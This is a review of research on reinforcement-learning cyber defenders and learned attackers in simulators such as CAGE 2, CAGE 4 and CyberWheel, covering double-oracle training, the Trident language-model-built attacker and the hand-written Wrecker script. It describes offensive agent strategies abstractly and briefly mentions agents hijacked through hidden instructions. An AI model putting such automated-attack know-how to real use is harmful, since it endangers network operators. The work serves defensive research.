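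Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude that defenders trained by reinforcement learning are vulnerable to simple deception. As evidence, they cite an experiment on a ten-machine network in which an attacker tried to steal data. The defender could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network, and with suitable settings it learned to trap the attacker among the decoys. When the attacker also performed actions typical of ordinary users, the attacker stole the data most of the time. However, their learning curve comes from a defender training against the deceptive attacker. It shows that deception made the task harder to learn, but doesn't measure how a fully trained defender performs when it first encounters deception.

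Supporters of equilibrium methods can answer part of the objection by treating the whole distribution of networks and attackers as one larger game with hidden information. Chance picks the network and the attacker's capabilities at the start of each episode, and the defender has to infer them. They can then use fictitious play to look for an equilibrium of that game, although the computation is harder and the guarantee still doesn't cover networks or attackers outside the distribution. Varying the environment also doesn't replace an adaptive opponent. McDonald points out that FARLAND trains only the defender, against two static attacker profiles.

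The 2025 paper by Hammar and colleagues instead allows the players' model of the game to be wrong. Its motivating example is NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Security researchers initially mistook it for ransomware, so many organisations prepared for extortion when the attackers' aim was destruction.

In the method of Hammar and colleagues, each player keeps a set of possible models, updates the probability of each from new evidence, and plans a few steps ahead using a model drawn from the set. They prove that once the real conditions stop changing, the probabilities concentrate on the models that best fit the evidence, even if none is correct. If play also stabilizes, it reaches a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each side does as well as its beliefs and limited planning allow. A player whose best available model is poor can still do badly at this equilibrium.

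The test ran on a working copy of a network with 64 servers, where the pattern of alerts changed halfway through. The defender adapted, and balanced blocking attacks against serving customers better than two standard Snort settings did. But it had only two models to choose between, one matching the alert pattern before the change and the other matching the pattern after it. The attacker attacked at every step, so the defender never had to adapt to a new attack strategy.

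## Growing populations of opponents, 2023 to 2026

Fictitious play needs capable attackers as well as capable defenders. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) asked in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* whether developers could do without the attackers. Their report, from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on interviews with 23 experts.

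Lohn and colleagues saw reasons both for and against building more capable attacking agents. The attackers in the CAGE Challenges follow a planned playbook, and more realistic scenarios might need more intelligent attackers to challenge the defenders. But a capable attacker could cause serious harm if someone leaked or stole it. They also could not tell which side would win if both became highly capable, and they suggested that building both might be wise only if there was reason to expect the defenders to win. They left the question open and called for research into which scenarios need attacking agents and how to limit those agents without weakening the defenders.

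Several later projects trained a growing pool of attackers as opponents, and some used the double-oracle method to decide how often each one should appear in training.

### The double-oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the method in 2003, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and each side has one. The method runs as follows:

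1. Start with a small pool of policies for each side.
2. Play every defender in the pool against every attacker, and record the average results in a table called the payoff matrix.
3. Solve the matrix for its Nash equilibrium, which gives each side a mixture of its policies.
4. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, searching all possible policies and not only those in the pool.
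5. Stop if neither best response improves on the current mixture. Otherwise, add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2.

Suppose the two-server game, with servers A (worth 10) and B (worth 6), gains a third server, D (worth 3). The defender still guards one server and the attacker still strikes one. Each pool starts with one policy.

| Round | Defenders in the pool | Attackers in the pool | Defender's loss at equilibrium | Policy added |
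|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Strike A | 0 | Strike B |
| 2 | Guard A | Strike A, strike B | 6 | Guard B |
| 3 | Guard A, guard B | Strike A, strike B | 3.75 | None |

In round 1, the attacker's best response to a defender that always guards A is to strike B. In round 2, the attacker always strikes B, so the defender's best response is to guard B. In round 3, the equilibrium is the familiar one, in which the defender guards A with probability 0.625. Server D is always open, but striking it earns only 3, less than the 3.75 the attacker already gets. Neither player can improve, so the method stops, having solved the game by measuring four of its nine possible pairings. If D were worth 5, striking it would earn the attacker more than 3.75, and the method would continue.

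The stopping rule adds up what the two best responses earn:

E = G_D(new defender, attacker mixture) + G_A(defender mixture, new attacker)

G_D and G_A are the average payoffs to the defender and the attacker. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs of the two current mixtures add up to 0, so any excess over 0 is what the players could gain by switching. E is 0 + 6 = 6 in each of the first two rounds, and −3.75 + 3.75 = 0 in the third.

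Unlike fictitious play, the double-oracle method recalculates the weights each round and can drop a poor early policy at once. If the best responses are exact, it converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games, so Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). PSRO trains each response by reinforcement learning and estimates the payoffs by simulation. It also allows other ways of weighting the pool, and with equal weights it becomes a form of fictitious play.

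### Making best responses cheaper

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) applied the method to CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, as part of the UK's ARCD programme. They objected to ranking defenders by their performance against the scripted opponents used to train them, especially because a deployed defender will often be unable to retrain.

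The researchers' main obstacle was training time. In preliminary runs with 5 million training steps per response, one round took about a day. They shortened most rounds of the CAGE 2 experiment to 1.5 million steps by starting from already trained policies instead of random networks.

They also added a shaping reward, a bonus that guides the agent during training. In CAGE 2, the heavy penalties come when the attacker reaches the operational server, long after the defender's mistakes in the user subnet. A bonus can provide earlier feedback, but a badly chosen one teaches the agent the wrong behavior. Palmer and colleagues cite agents that circled a goal to collect a bonus for being near it, and football agents that stopped trying to score once they were rewarded for passing.

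Potential-based shaping avoids this. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = τ(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

Here τ sets the size of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is −8 when the attacker holds an enterprise server and −2 when it holds only a user machine. With τ and γ equal to 1, a defender that pushes the attacker back earns 6 immediately and loses 6 if the attacker returns, so repeating this cycle earns nothing. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, and if the final potential is 0, only the starting state's potential remains. No policy can change that amount, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

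A PPO agent trains a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. For Φ, Palmer and colleagues put the value functions of earlier responses on a common scale and averaged them, using each policy's weight in the current equilibrium.

Their third change, multiple response oracles, trains several responses per round with different methods and adds all of them to the matrix. A response that is second-best in one round may be useful later against a different mixture of attackers. Adding them all preserves the convergence guarantee because the best new response is still included.

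### The attacker that early rounds missed

In CAGE 2, Palmer and colleagues trained two kinds of defender. One was the Cardiff agent without its selector, because identifying newly trained attackers was beyond the study's scope. The other was an open-source graph-based defender by King and Bowman. The attackers used PPO with action masking, which removes invalid moves from their choices. Their reward was the negative of the defender's.

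After about 20 rounds, the method seemed to have converged. Neither side had found a significant improvement since round 11, and the attacker mixture earned 27.30 points per episode. Palmer and colleagues then trained one more attacker from a random network for the full 5 million steps, and it earned 93.05 points against the same defender mixture.

Adding this attacker to the matrix shifted the equilibrium's weight between the defenders and reduced the attacker's payoff to 29.75. The defenders already in the pool could handle the new attack if mixed in the right proportions, but the method had no basis for choosing those proportions until someone found the attack. If deployed, the earlier mixture would have lost more than three times as much as its equilibrium score suggested.

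Later attempts to beat the final mixtures failed. Palmer and colleagues varied the training settings against the mixtures from just before the final round, where the attackers' payoff was close to 30. In the table, attackers' scores are their own payoffs, so higher is better, while defenders do better with scores closer to zero.

| New response | Starting network | Without shaping | With shaping |
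|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based defender | Already trained | −38.3 | −29.8 |
| Graph-based defender | Random | −29.5 | −27.8 |
| Cardiff defender | Random | −31.2 | −30.3 |
| Attacker | Already trained | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Attacker | Random | 28.6 | 29.5 |

Shaping clearly helped the graph-based defenders that started from a trained network, based on averages of ten runs. It made no significant difference to the attackers that also started from a trained network. The results for agents that started from random networks come from one run each, and the differences are too small to interpret. The attackers that started from a trained network earned about 5 points less than the mixture they were supposed to beat, so starting this way saved a lot of time but made the search for weaknesses less thorough.

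### Reading a negative exploitability

Miles, a co-author of the study, had reported earlier results from the same approach in October 2024. Miles's conference poster, *AI vs. AI*, defines exploitability as the attacker's gain from switching from its current strategy to the best response it can find. It gives this gain before and after training in CAGE 2 and in PrimAITE, a simulator developed for ARCD.

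| Simulator | How the attacker learned | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The two simulators score episodes differently, so scores are comparable only within each row. In PrimAITE, the attacker could still gain by switching, but 81% less than before. In CAGE 2, the new attacker earned 12.50 points less than the strategy it was meant to replace.

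A true best response can never do worse than the current strategy, because the attacker could keep that strategy. In the three-server example, the attacker earns 3.75 at equilibrium. If its training went badly and produced a policy that always strikes D, that policy would earn 3, and the measured exploitability would be −0.75 instead of the true value of 0.

The −12.50 is therefore evidence that training fell at least 12.50 points short of a best response, apart from random variation in the scores. The result shows only that this attacker's training found no improvement, although Miles describes it as "red unable to win". The 93-point attacker appeared after about ten rounds in which shorter training had found nothing, so such a result can be misleading.

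Palmer and colleagues allow for this by calling the outcome a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can find an improvement with the computing power it has. This is an approximate equilibrium in the ordinary sense only if each side has enough computing power to find near-best responses.

### Which defenders survived

The final CAGE 2 mixture contained only graph-based defenders. One round earlier, the defender's equilibrium had split its weight among five policies, each receiving between 10% and 30%.

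All but one of the Cardiff responses and seven of the graph-based responses were weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy did at least as well against every attacker in the matrix and better against at least one. Palmer and colleagues had removed the selector that the design of the CAGE 2 winner depends on, so these results don't show how well the complete agent would perform.

They also tested the published version of the graph-based defender against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. The defender lost 117.82 points per episode. The attacker took over the machine User2, found the address of an enterprise server and attacked it repeatedly with two exploits that immediately give full control. It held that server for about 60% of the episode and forced the defender to carry out restorations repeatedly, each of which reduced the defender's reward. McDonald's attackers had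 found a similar strategy in their small CybORG network.

The same attacker took only 21.96 points from the final mixture and seldom got beyond the user subnet. However, Palmer and colleagues calculated that mixture with the attacker already in the pool. The 93.05 points it took from the earlier mixture are a better guide to how a population-trained defender copes with an attack nobody has yet found.

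In CAGE 4, the starting defender was KEEP, another graph-based agent by King, which gives each of the five blue agents its own networks. KEEP scored −448.24 against an attacker trained against it for 5 million steps. New defenders trained against that attacker scored −378.27 without shaping and −368.76 with it. They blocked traffic into the most valuable zones much more often than KEEP, which had rarely done so. KEEP's weight in the equilibrium fell to zero after one round.

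Hardly anything changed after that. The defender's equilibrium score was −408.67 after the first round, −412.7 after five and −411.91 at the end. Attackers trained for the full 5 million steps stopped improving after 2 million and did not match the existing mixture.

The equilibrium may be real, or the attackers' training may have stalled. KEEP scored −1,116 against the hand-written attacker that Rice and colleagues later built, far below its −448 against the first learned attacker. The two studies may differ in their settings, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether the learned attackers had come close to KEEP's worst case.

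### Populations beyond the CAGE Challenges

Another ARCD project combined a population of opponents with a wide range of networks. Miles reports that its researchers had GPT-4, a large language model, write 80 synthetic network configurations with an average of 24 computers each. Security specialists checked them for realism, and the researchers used 60 for training and 20 for testing.

Attackers and defenders then evolved together as two populations, both using graph neural networks. The attackers had to discover the network as they went, while the defenders saw all of it except undetected intrusions. The attackers entered at the third step of each episode, which gave the defenders time to place decoys. The attackers learned to scan machines, exploit services and read files.

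The researchers compared defenders trained on 1, 5 and 20 networks by testing them on the 20 test networks against the same population of attackers. Defenders trained on more networks did better. The comparison varied the number of networks but not the range of opponents, so it does not measure how much the evolving attackers contributed. By October 2024, ARCD's Project Odin had also begun training its learned attacker and its defenders together.

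*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) tested population training more directly, in a much simpler game. The game extends FlipIt, in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a server or a password. Either side can take control by "flipping" the resource, at a penalty to its score, but neither automatically sees when the other has moved. PoolFlip allows several resources and adds an action that checks who is in control for a smaller penalty.

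At each step, a player earns points for every resource it holds and loses points for the action it takes. If a player loses 5 points for a flip and earns 1 point per step for holding the resource, it must hold the resource for five steps to break even. Flipping at every step would keep control but lose points overall. The best timing depends on the opponent, which makes the game a natural test of overfitting.

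The scripted opponents include one that flips at regular intervals, one that acts in bursts and one that becomes more aggressive when its opponent does. Cadet and colleagues trained defenders with Flip-PSRO, their version of PSRO, and with iterated best response, which trains each new policy only against the latest opponent.

| Defender | Average reward, scripts in the training pool | Average reward, unseen scripts |
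|---|---|---|
| Flip-PSRO | 31 | 32 |
| Iterated best response | 23 | 14 |
| Best scripted defender | 13.8 | – |

Flip-PSRO kept its performance against unfamiliar opponents, while iterated best response lost more than a third of its reward. This is good evidence that training against a pool of opponents prepares a defender for unfamiliar ones better than training against a single recent opponent. But the unfamiliar opponents were also scripts, so the test has the same limits as swapping one CAGE script for another.

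Cadet and colleagues also based some entries in the payoff matrix on how long each side controlled the resource, so that the equilibrium would favour defenders that hold it. They did this because a defender can earn a respectable reward by making few flips while the attacker holds the resource for long periods.

### The cost of a large pool

Every new policy has to play the whole opposing pool. If each round adds two defenders and one attacker, 23 rounds produce 46 × 23 = 1,058 pairings. Doubling the number of rounds quadruples the pairings, and each pairing needs enough episodes for a reliable average.

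Lanier and colleagues treat these simulations as the main bottleneck, because a training run has a fixed length and solving the matrix takes milliseconds. Whether the simulations are the bottleneck depends on the experiment. If each pairing is run for 100 episodes, as in Palmer and colleagues' work, and each episode lasts 100 steps, 1,058 pairings take about 11 million simulator steps. Training the 69 policies for 1.5 million steps each would take about 104 million. With 1,000 episodes per pairing, as in Kiely and colleagues' evaluation of CAGE 2, the simulations would take almost the same number of steps as training.

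Palmer and colleagues suggest removing dominated policies from the matrix, which would have considerably reduced the computation they needed. But a discarded policy may become valuable against a later attacker, so researchers would have to recheck the discarded ones from time to time.

In September 2026, Lanier and colleagues proposed a way to leave most pairings unplayed, called Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling. It works in four steps:

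1. Describe each policy by a short list of numbers, for example by recording how it acts in a fixed set of test situations.
2. Train several small neural networks to predict the result of any pairing from these descriptions, using every result measured so far. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain.
3. Solve the game many times with different plausible values for the missing results, and average the weight each policy receives.
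4. Simulate the pairing with the highest score, which is the defender's weight times the attacker's weight times the uncertainty of the prediction. Occasionally simulate a random pairing instead.

The random choices are necessary because two policies with the same description can produce very different results. No rule based only on descriptions and past results could detect the difference.

The method deliberately leaves some predictions inaccurate, so Lanier and colleagues had to show that these errors do little harm. An older result limits how far the calculated equilibrium can be from a true one to twice the largest error anywhere in the matrix. They proved a tighter limit for what the defender could gain by switching policies:

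gain ≤ 2 · max_i Σ_j |e_ij| · q_j

Here e_ij is the error in the payoff of defender i against attacker j, and q_j is the weight of attacker j in the equilibrium. The same limit holds for the attacker with the roles reversed. If the only error is 10 points in a payoff against an attacker with a weight of 1%, the old limit is 20 and the new one is 0.2.

To rule out any harm from predicted results, a researcher needs to measure every defender against each attacker with nonzero weight in the equilibrium, and every attacker against each defender with nonzero weight. With 50 policies on each side and five of each in the equilibrium, that takes 250 + 250 − 25 = 475 of the 2,500 pairings.

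On three artificial games, the new limits were four to six times tighter than the old one. With the same number of simulations, the method also found less exploitable equilibria than three established methods. It did best at the smallest budgets on two cyber-defence simulators, CyGym and a new game in which the machines are AI agents that an attacker can hijack with hidden instructions. The prediction model accounted for 62% of the improvement over random sampling, and the scoring rule for the rest. On a fixed pool, where the model has no earlier rounds to learn from, an older search method did better at small budgets.

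The guarantee covers only the policies in the pool. Filling in the matrix with less compute could not have revealed Palmer and colleagues' 93-point attacker, because that attacker did not exist until they trained for longer.

Other researchers have worked on the training step. In *CyGym* (2025), a player can act on any combination of devices at once, so a network with 20 devices offers more than a million combinations. To choose among them, it searches by changing one part of the combined action at a time and keeping the candidates with the highest learned value estimates. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) adds a learned controller that narrows the defender's options, which speeds up the training of each response without changing the rest of the double-oracle loop.

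### Limiting the attackers

The danger that Lohn and colleagues raised depends partly on how realistic the simulator is. An attacker trained in CybORG chooses abstract commands such as "exploit" and "escalate", so anyone who stole the attacker would still have to connect it to real tools. ARCD's newer environment, CAESAR, is much closer to real operations. Miles reports that its attacker acts through Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for penetration testing, and that the team had successfully transferred agents from the simulator to an emulated network for the first time.

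Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that such attackers could be misused, but argue that a robust defender has to train against worst-case attacks. If they are right, limiting the attackers, as Lohn and colleagues propose, could make defenders less robust. Developers could restrict the attacker's training time, but in CAGE 2 the shorter training runs missed the most damaging attack. They could also keep the attacker's commands abstract, which would make a stolen agent less useful but leave the defender untested against the details of real attacks.

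## Learned attackers against frozen defenders, August 2026

Palmer and colleagues trained new attackers in a loop while the defenders also kept changing. *Trident* (Masukawa and colleagues, August 2026) froze five finished defenders and trained a separate attacker against each one. Unusually, a language model designs the attacker, which then runs as an ordinary computer program.

### How a language model produces an attacker

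Trident uses three language models from Qwen, a family of openly available models. Each round of training runs as follows:

1. A filter goes through the log of an earlier episode. It keeps the important events, such as successful exploits, and a random sample of the rest. A model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) then condenses the result into a summary.
2. A planner with 7 billion parameters reads the summary and writes a strategy in outline, for example which kinds of host to favour.
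3. A coding model of the same size turns the outline into a program. If the program crashes in a quick check, the coding model sees the error message and tries again, up to three times.
4. The program plays a whole episode against the frozen defender, and the planner receives a reward based on the log.

Only the planner learns, starting from more than 13,000 logs of scripted attackers facing a trained defender. Twelve of the attackers ran in CAGE 4 and five in a second simulator, CyberWheel. Masukawa and colleagues held back about 5% of the logs for testing.

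The planner makes one decision per episode, whereas a PPO attacker picks a move at every step. The planner's task is therefore a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a context, chooses once and receives a reward. Deciding once avoids running a language model at each of the 500 steps in a CAGE 4 episode, which would be very slow.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the planner write eight strategies for the same summary and compares their rewards. Strategy i gets the advantage

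A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a group of four strategies earned rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean would be 5 and the standard deviation about 2.2, so the advantages would be about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes strategies with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. As in PPO, a limit keeps each update small, and a penalty keeps the planner close to the original model.

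The reward counts events in the log. In CAGE 4, the planner earns 0.3 each time its program gains root access, 0.2 for each Impact action, 0.1 for user access and 0.05 for a scan, plus a small bonus for efficiency. It loses 0.1 for each failed exploit, 0.05 for each invalid action, 5 for a program that still crashes after the repairs, and 10 for each attempt to read hidden simulator data.

This reward does not directly include the defender's losses. The two are closely correlated (between −0.87 and −0.94 across the CAGE 4 defenders), but they can diverge. The planner earns more for root access than for an Impact, although only the Impact lowers the defender's score. An attacker rewarded for the defender's actual losses might do more damage than Trident did.

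### A program that stays fixed during play

The attacker that Masukawa and colleagues describe as adaptive changes between episodes, while the planner trains. The program's code stays fixed during an episode, although it can contain rules that respond to events.

The program replaces only part of the attacker. In CAGE 4 it modifies the stock script, FiniteStateRedAgent, and can change the action probabilities, the priority of different hosts, and how the agent updates its records after each observation. In CyberWheel it only chooses the next target, and the simulator's standard attacker carries out a set sequence of steps there. Trident therefore uses training, rather than a person's judgement, to search among variants of existing scripts.

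This restriction makes the task easier because every variant inherits a working method for breaking into machines. It also means the results provide no evidence about attacks that the underlying script cannot perform.

### The five defenders

Four of the defenders play CAGE 4 and one plays CyberWheel:

- The graph-based agent has the same design as KEEP. Masukawa and colleagues retrained it from the published code.
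- HMARL3 and HMARL4 are two variants of a hierarchical agent, in which a master policy decides what kind of task to do next and a specialised policy picks the action.
- Decentralised MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning) trains each of the five blue agents separately, using only what that agent can observe.
- CyberWheel's PPO agent protects a network of 15 machines, partly by placing decoys. It trained against a scripted attacker that tries to take down the servers.

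*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the hierarchical design, in which a master policy chooses between specialised policies that either investigate machines or recover them. In the Expert version, the master policy is a hand-written rule that chooses recovery if there are signs of compromise and investigation otherwise. The Meta version uses a learned master policy instead.

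Masukawa and colleagues do not say which versions they attacked. Rice and colleagues identify HMARL3 as Expert, and the scores are similar. HMARL3 scored −132.63 against the stock script, and Singh and colleagues report −129.53 for Expert. HMARL4 is harder to identify, because it scored −940.87 against the stock script, while Meta scored −181.62 in its developers' own tests. HMARL4 was already failing against the stock script before anyone trained an attacker against it.

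A smaller uncertainty is whether the version of the graph-based agent in Trident's public repository produced the published results. Rice and colleagues found that this version has a larger network than the one the paper describes, and different training settings. The repository contains no statement about which version was used.

### How far the scores fell

The table shows each defender's average score against four attackers. The untrained planner is the same 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The PPO attacker is a conventional learned agent, described below. For CAGE 4, each average covers three runs of 500 episodes.

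| Defender | Stock script | PPO attacker | Untrained planner | Trident | Fall under Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202.34 | −311.11 | −498.74 | −2,083.68 | 930% |
| HMARL3 | −132.63 | −271.88 | −598.09 | −849.85 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | −940.87 | −314.52 | −1,701.01 | −2,241.72 | 138% |
| Decentralised MARL | −171.09 | −262.13 | −435.84 | −1,716.73 | 903% |
| CyberWheel PPO | 4,574.59 | −66.35 | 2,107.84 | 35.70 | 99% |

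The last column divides the fall in score by the size of the score against the stock script:

fall = (score against script − score against new attacker) / |score against script|

For the graph-based agent, this is (−202.34 + 2,083.68) / 202.34, or about 930%. The headline figure of 628% is the plain average of the four CAGE 4 percentages.

The same damage produces a larger percentage for a defender that does well against the script, because the denominator is smaller. HMARL4 lost 1,301 more points to Trident than to the script and HMARL3 lost 717 more, yet HMARL3's percentage is almost four times as high. Adding up the four defenders' scores before dividing gives a fall of 376% instead of 628%. The CyberWheel percentage follows the same formula, but its defender starts with a positive score, so 100% means that the score has dropped to zero, and the 99% there is not on the same scale as the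 628%.

The losses in points are large. According to Rice and colleagues, a defender that does nothing scores −6,592.68 against the stock script. The graph-based agent prevented about 97% of that loss against the same script, but against a learned attacker its score fell to roughly a third of the do-nothing figure. Hand-written variants of the script had done much less damage. Singh and colleagues tried four, and the most harmful, which concentrates on Impact, lowered Expert's score by 173 points, while Trident lowered HMARL3's by 850.

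### Why the defenders failed

Masukawa and colleagues conclude that defenders trained against scripts learn the scripts' fixed behaviour, which leaves weaknesses that testing against the same scripts cannot reveal. Their results establish that serious weaknesses went unnoticed, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. An attacker may do more damage because it exploits a gap in a particular defender's training, or because it is more effective against any defence.

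Wolk and colleagues separated these possibilities in CAGE 2 by also testing untrained defenders, but Masukawa and colleagues report no such control. They also don't test an attacker trained against one defender on the others, which would show whether the defenders share weaknesses. Every defender in the study learned against a script, so the study can't compare them with defenders trained another way.

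Against HMARL3, the untrained planner accounts for 465 of the 717 additional points lost, so most of the harm came from rewriting the script, before any reinforcement learning. Against the graph-based agent, it accounts for only 296 of 1,881 points. Training probably contributed somewhat more than the remaining points in each case, because the untrained planner's average leaves out programs that failed to run, while Trident's average includes the penalties for failures.

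Masukawa and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an untrained planner. It worsened the CAGE 4 scores by an average of 49%, compared with 183% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. They attribute the gap to their prompts, which they had developed around the smaller model. GPT-4o was also far behind the leading models by August 2026, so the comparison doesn't show that a small trained planner would beat a current large one.

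### The attacker trained by PPO

Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate PPO attacker against each frozen defender to test whether any attacker that learns this way will find the defender's weaknesses. Each attacker uses a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. In CAGE 4, it keeps the stock script's records of each host but chooses the host and action itself at every step. If the combination is impossible, it does nothing for that step and receives a small penalty.

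The learned attacker trained for 4 million simulator steps per defender, more than three times the 1.2 million that Trident used in CAGE 4, but it worsened the defenders' scores by an average of only 36%. It did more damage than the script against three of them. Against HMARL4, it took 314.52 points, far fewer than the 940.87 taken by the script it was meant to improve on.

The PPO attacker had the script's records and roughly the same choice of actions, so its training against HMARL4 fell at least 626 points short of a best response. The shortfall was larger against the graph-based agent, where the PPO attacker caused 109 points of extra damage, less than 6% of the 1,881 that Trident caused.

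Under attack from a PPO agent trained for the purpose, the graph-based agent's loss rises from 202 to 311 points. A researcher who had only that attacker might have called the graph-based agent fairly robust. Palmer and colleagues' apparent equilibrium in CAGE 4 was also based on PPO attackers that had stopped improving. Trident's result of −2,084 adds to the doubt about whether those attackers were close to the worst case, although the two studies used different versions of the graph-based agent.

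In CyberWheel the ranking reversed. The defender scored −66.35 against the PPO attacker, about 102 points lower than against Trident, and this gap is larger than the variation between runs. The PPO attacker may have done better because the task is smaller, with 15 machines and 100 steps per episode, which leaves step-by-step learning less to explore. It may also have had more freedom, since Trident could change only the choice of target. Masukawa and colleagues tested neither explanation.

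Learning alone therefore does not make an attacker stronger than a script. In CAGE 4, a long attack has to succeed at several stages before it does much harm, and an attacker that learns move by move has to discover the whole sequence. Trident starts with both a script that already completes the sequence and a language model trained on text about network attacks. The number of simulator steps does not reflect either advantage.

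### What the learned strategies did

Masukawa and colleagues give one example from each simulator. In CAGE 4, the stock script chooses among known hosts regardless of its progress on each. The learned program prioritizes hosts it fully controls, then hosts where it has user access, and finally hosts it has only found or scanned. It therefore spends more time where it can disrupt services, an idea that Rice and colleagues later used in their hand-written attacker, Wrecker.

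In CyberWheel, the standard attacker works through the servers in the order it found them and can waste time on decoys. The learned attacker counts its failures on each host and moves on after repeated failures. It has no information about which hosts are decoys, so it has to infer this from the results of its attacks.

At first, the attacker earned points for disrupting decoys while the defender earned points for misleading it, and both scores rose together during training. Masukawa and colleagues then subtracted 0.5 from the attacker's reward for each contact with a decoy, after which it learned to avoid them. The attacker worked out how to recognise decoys, but the researchers had built the incentive to avoid them into its reward.

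Each of these strategies is a short rule that a person could have written, although the paper presents them as ones that fixed scripts cannot represent. One of the 12 scripts in Trident's own CAGE 4 collection already stops trying to exploit a host after three failures. The scripts lacked a good combination of rules and probabilities. When Rice and colleagues ran the released version of KEEP against eight of the scripts in that collection, only one did more damage than the stock script, which suggests that people often guess wrong about what will hurt a defender.

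The examples do not show how much of the damage each rule caused. Measuring this would require adding the rules to the stock script one at a time and running each version against the same defender.

### Limits of the search

Using Trident in a new environment would require rebuilding its prompts, log filters and reward by hand. Masukawa and colleagues note that the prompts and filters are specific to each simulator, and that the reward depends on the simulator's log format and actions. The CyberWheel test used only one small network, although the simulator can handle more than 100,000 machines.

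The reported averages may understate how strong an attacker the method can find. In one experiment against HMARL3, Masukawa and colleagues allowed the coding model only one attempt at each program. The three training runs ended at −646, −1,358 and −741, while the full method gave three results close to −850. They treat the −1,358 as an outlier and prefer the full method for its consistency, which is sensible if the goal is to train attackers reliably. But a defender's worst case depends on the strongest attacker anyone can find, so the outlier is the better estimate of how badly HMARL3 can fail.

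Masukawa and colleagues published their code while acknowledging that attackers could misuse it. They argue that others will develop such methods anyway, so defenders gain more from openness than from secrecy. They expect the risk to grow as simulators become more realistic. The hardware they used is already modest by the standards of the field, with two data-centre graphics processors for training the planner and one for running the other models.

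### The fixed attacker as a known pitfall

Masukawa and colleagues cite a review by McFadden and colleagues as evidence that the problem is widespread. They say the review lists the fixed attacker among the field's most prevalent evaluation pitfalls. The review defines 11 pitfalls and finds an average of 5.8 per paper across 66 papers. It includes fixed attackers under non-stationarity, the failure to deal with a task that changes over time. Non-stationarity is the third most common pitfall if only clear cases count, and the sixth if partial cases also count.

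McFadden and colleagues treat training under unchanging conditions as a deployment problem, because the agent may fail once conditions change. Masukawa and colleagues are more concerned with evaluation, since testing a defender against the script used in training can make a weak defender look strong. A better test would expose the weakness but would not make the defender any safer.

The review includes a small experiment on MiniCAGE, a version of the CAGE 2 network. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders against B_line, Meander or a mixture, and tested each against all three.

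| Trained against | Tested against B_line | Tested against Meander | Tested against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

They conclude that varied training reduces brittleness, but the support is modest. On the mixture, the defender with varied training beat the B_line specialist by only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. Its worst result, −79.2, was much better than the B_line specialist's −104.1 but no better than the Meander specialist's −79.0.

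Another part of the experiment kept the attacker's strategy fixed and changed the order of moves. A defender that always moved first in training scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first scored −15.8 in that order and −21.0 when it was reversed. Defenders can thus come to depend on the simulator's timing as well as the opponent's strategy, and training against a stronger attacker would not necessarily prevent this.

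McFadden and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders alternately or at the same time, then testing the defenders against strategies they have never faced.

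## A hand-written attacker and an audit of the scores, November 2026

Trident's attackers did great damage, but it was unclear whether they had found gaps in each defender's training or would have hurt any defence. Rice and colleagues produced a collapse of similar size with a hand-written script. Their audit of CAGE 4 gives evidence on both explanations and measures how much a score can change when the defender and attacker stay the same.

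### How Wrecker differs from the stock script

Wrecker is an edited version of the stock CAGE 4 attacker, FiniteStateRedAgent. Rice and colleagues chose Wrecker's settings themselves, without a search or a language model. It has the same states and actions as the stock script, but has new action probabilities in six of the eight active states and prefers to return to hosts where it already has root access.

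The main changes in probability apply to hosts whose subnet the attacker has not yet scanned for other machines:

| Attacker's progress on the host | Next action | Stock script | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the host exists | Scan its services | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Has scanned its services | Exploit | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Has user access | Escalate to root | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Has root access | Impact or Degrade | 0.50 | 0.95 |

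If every action succeeds, the stock script needs about 4.2 actions on average to gain root access on a newly discovered host, and Wrecker needs about 3.6. Once the attacker has scanned the subnet, the two scripts' probabilities are almost the same.

The preference for held hosts is a bigger change from the stock script, which picks its next host at random from those it knows. Wrecker puts 64% of the weight in this choice on hosts where it has root access. If an attacker knows ten hosts, has root access on one of them and has scanned its subnet, the stock script returns to that host about 10% of the time and Wrecker about 64%. Both then use Impact or Degrade, the only two attacker actions that directly reduce the defender's score.

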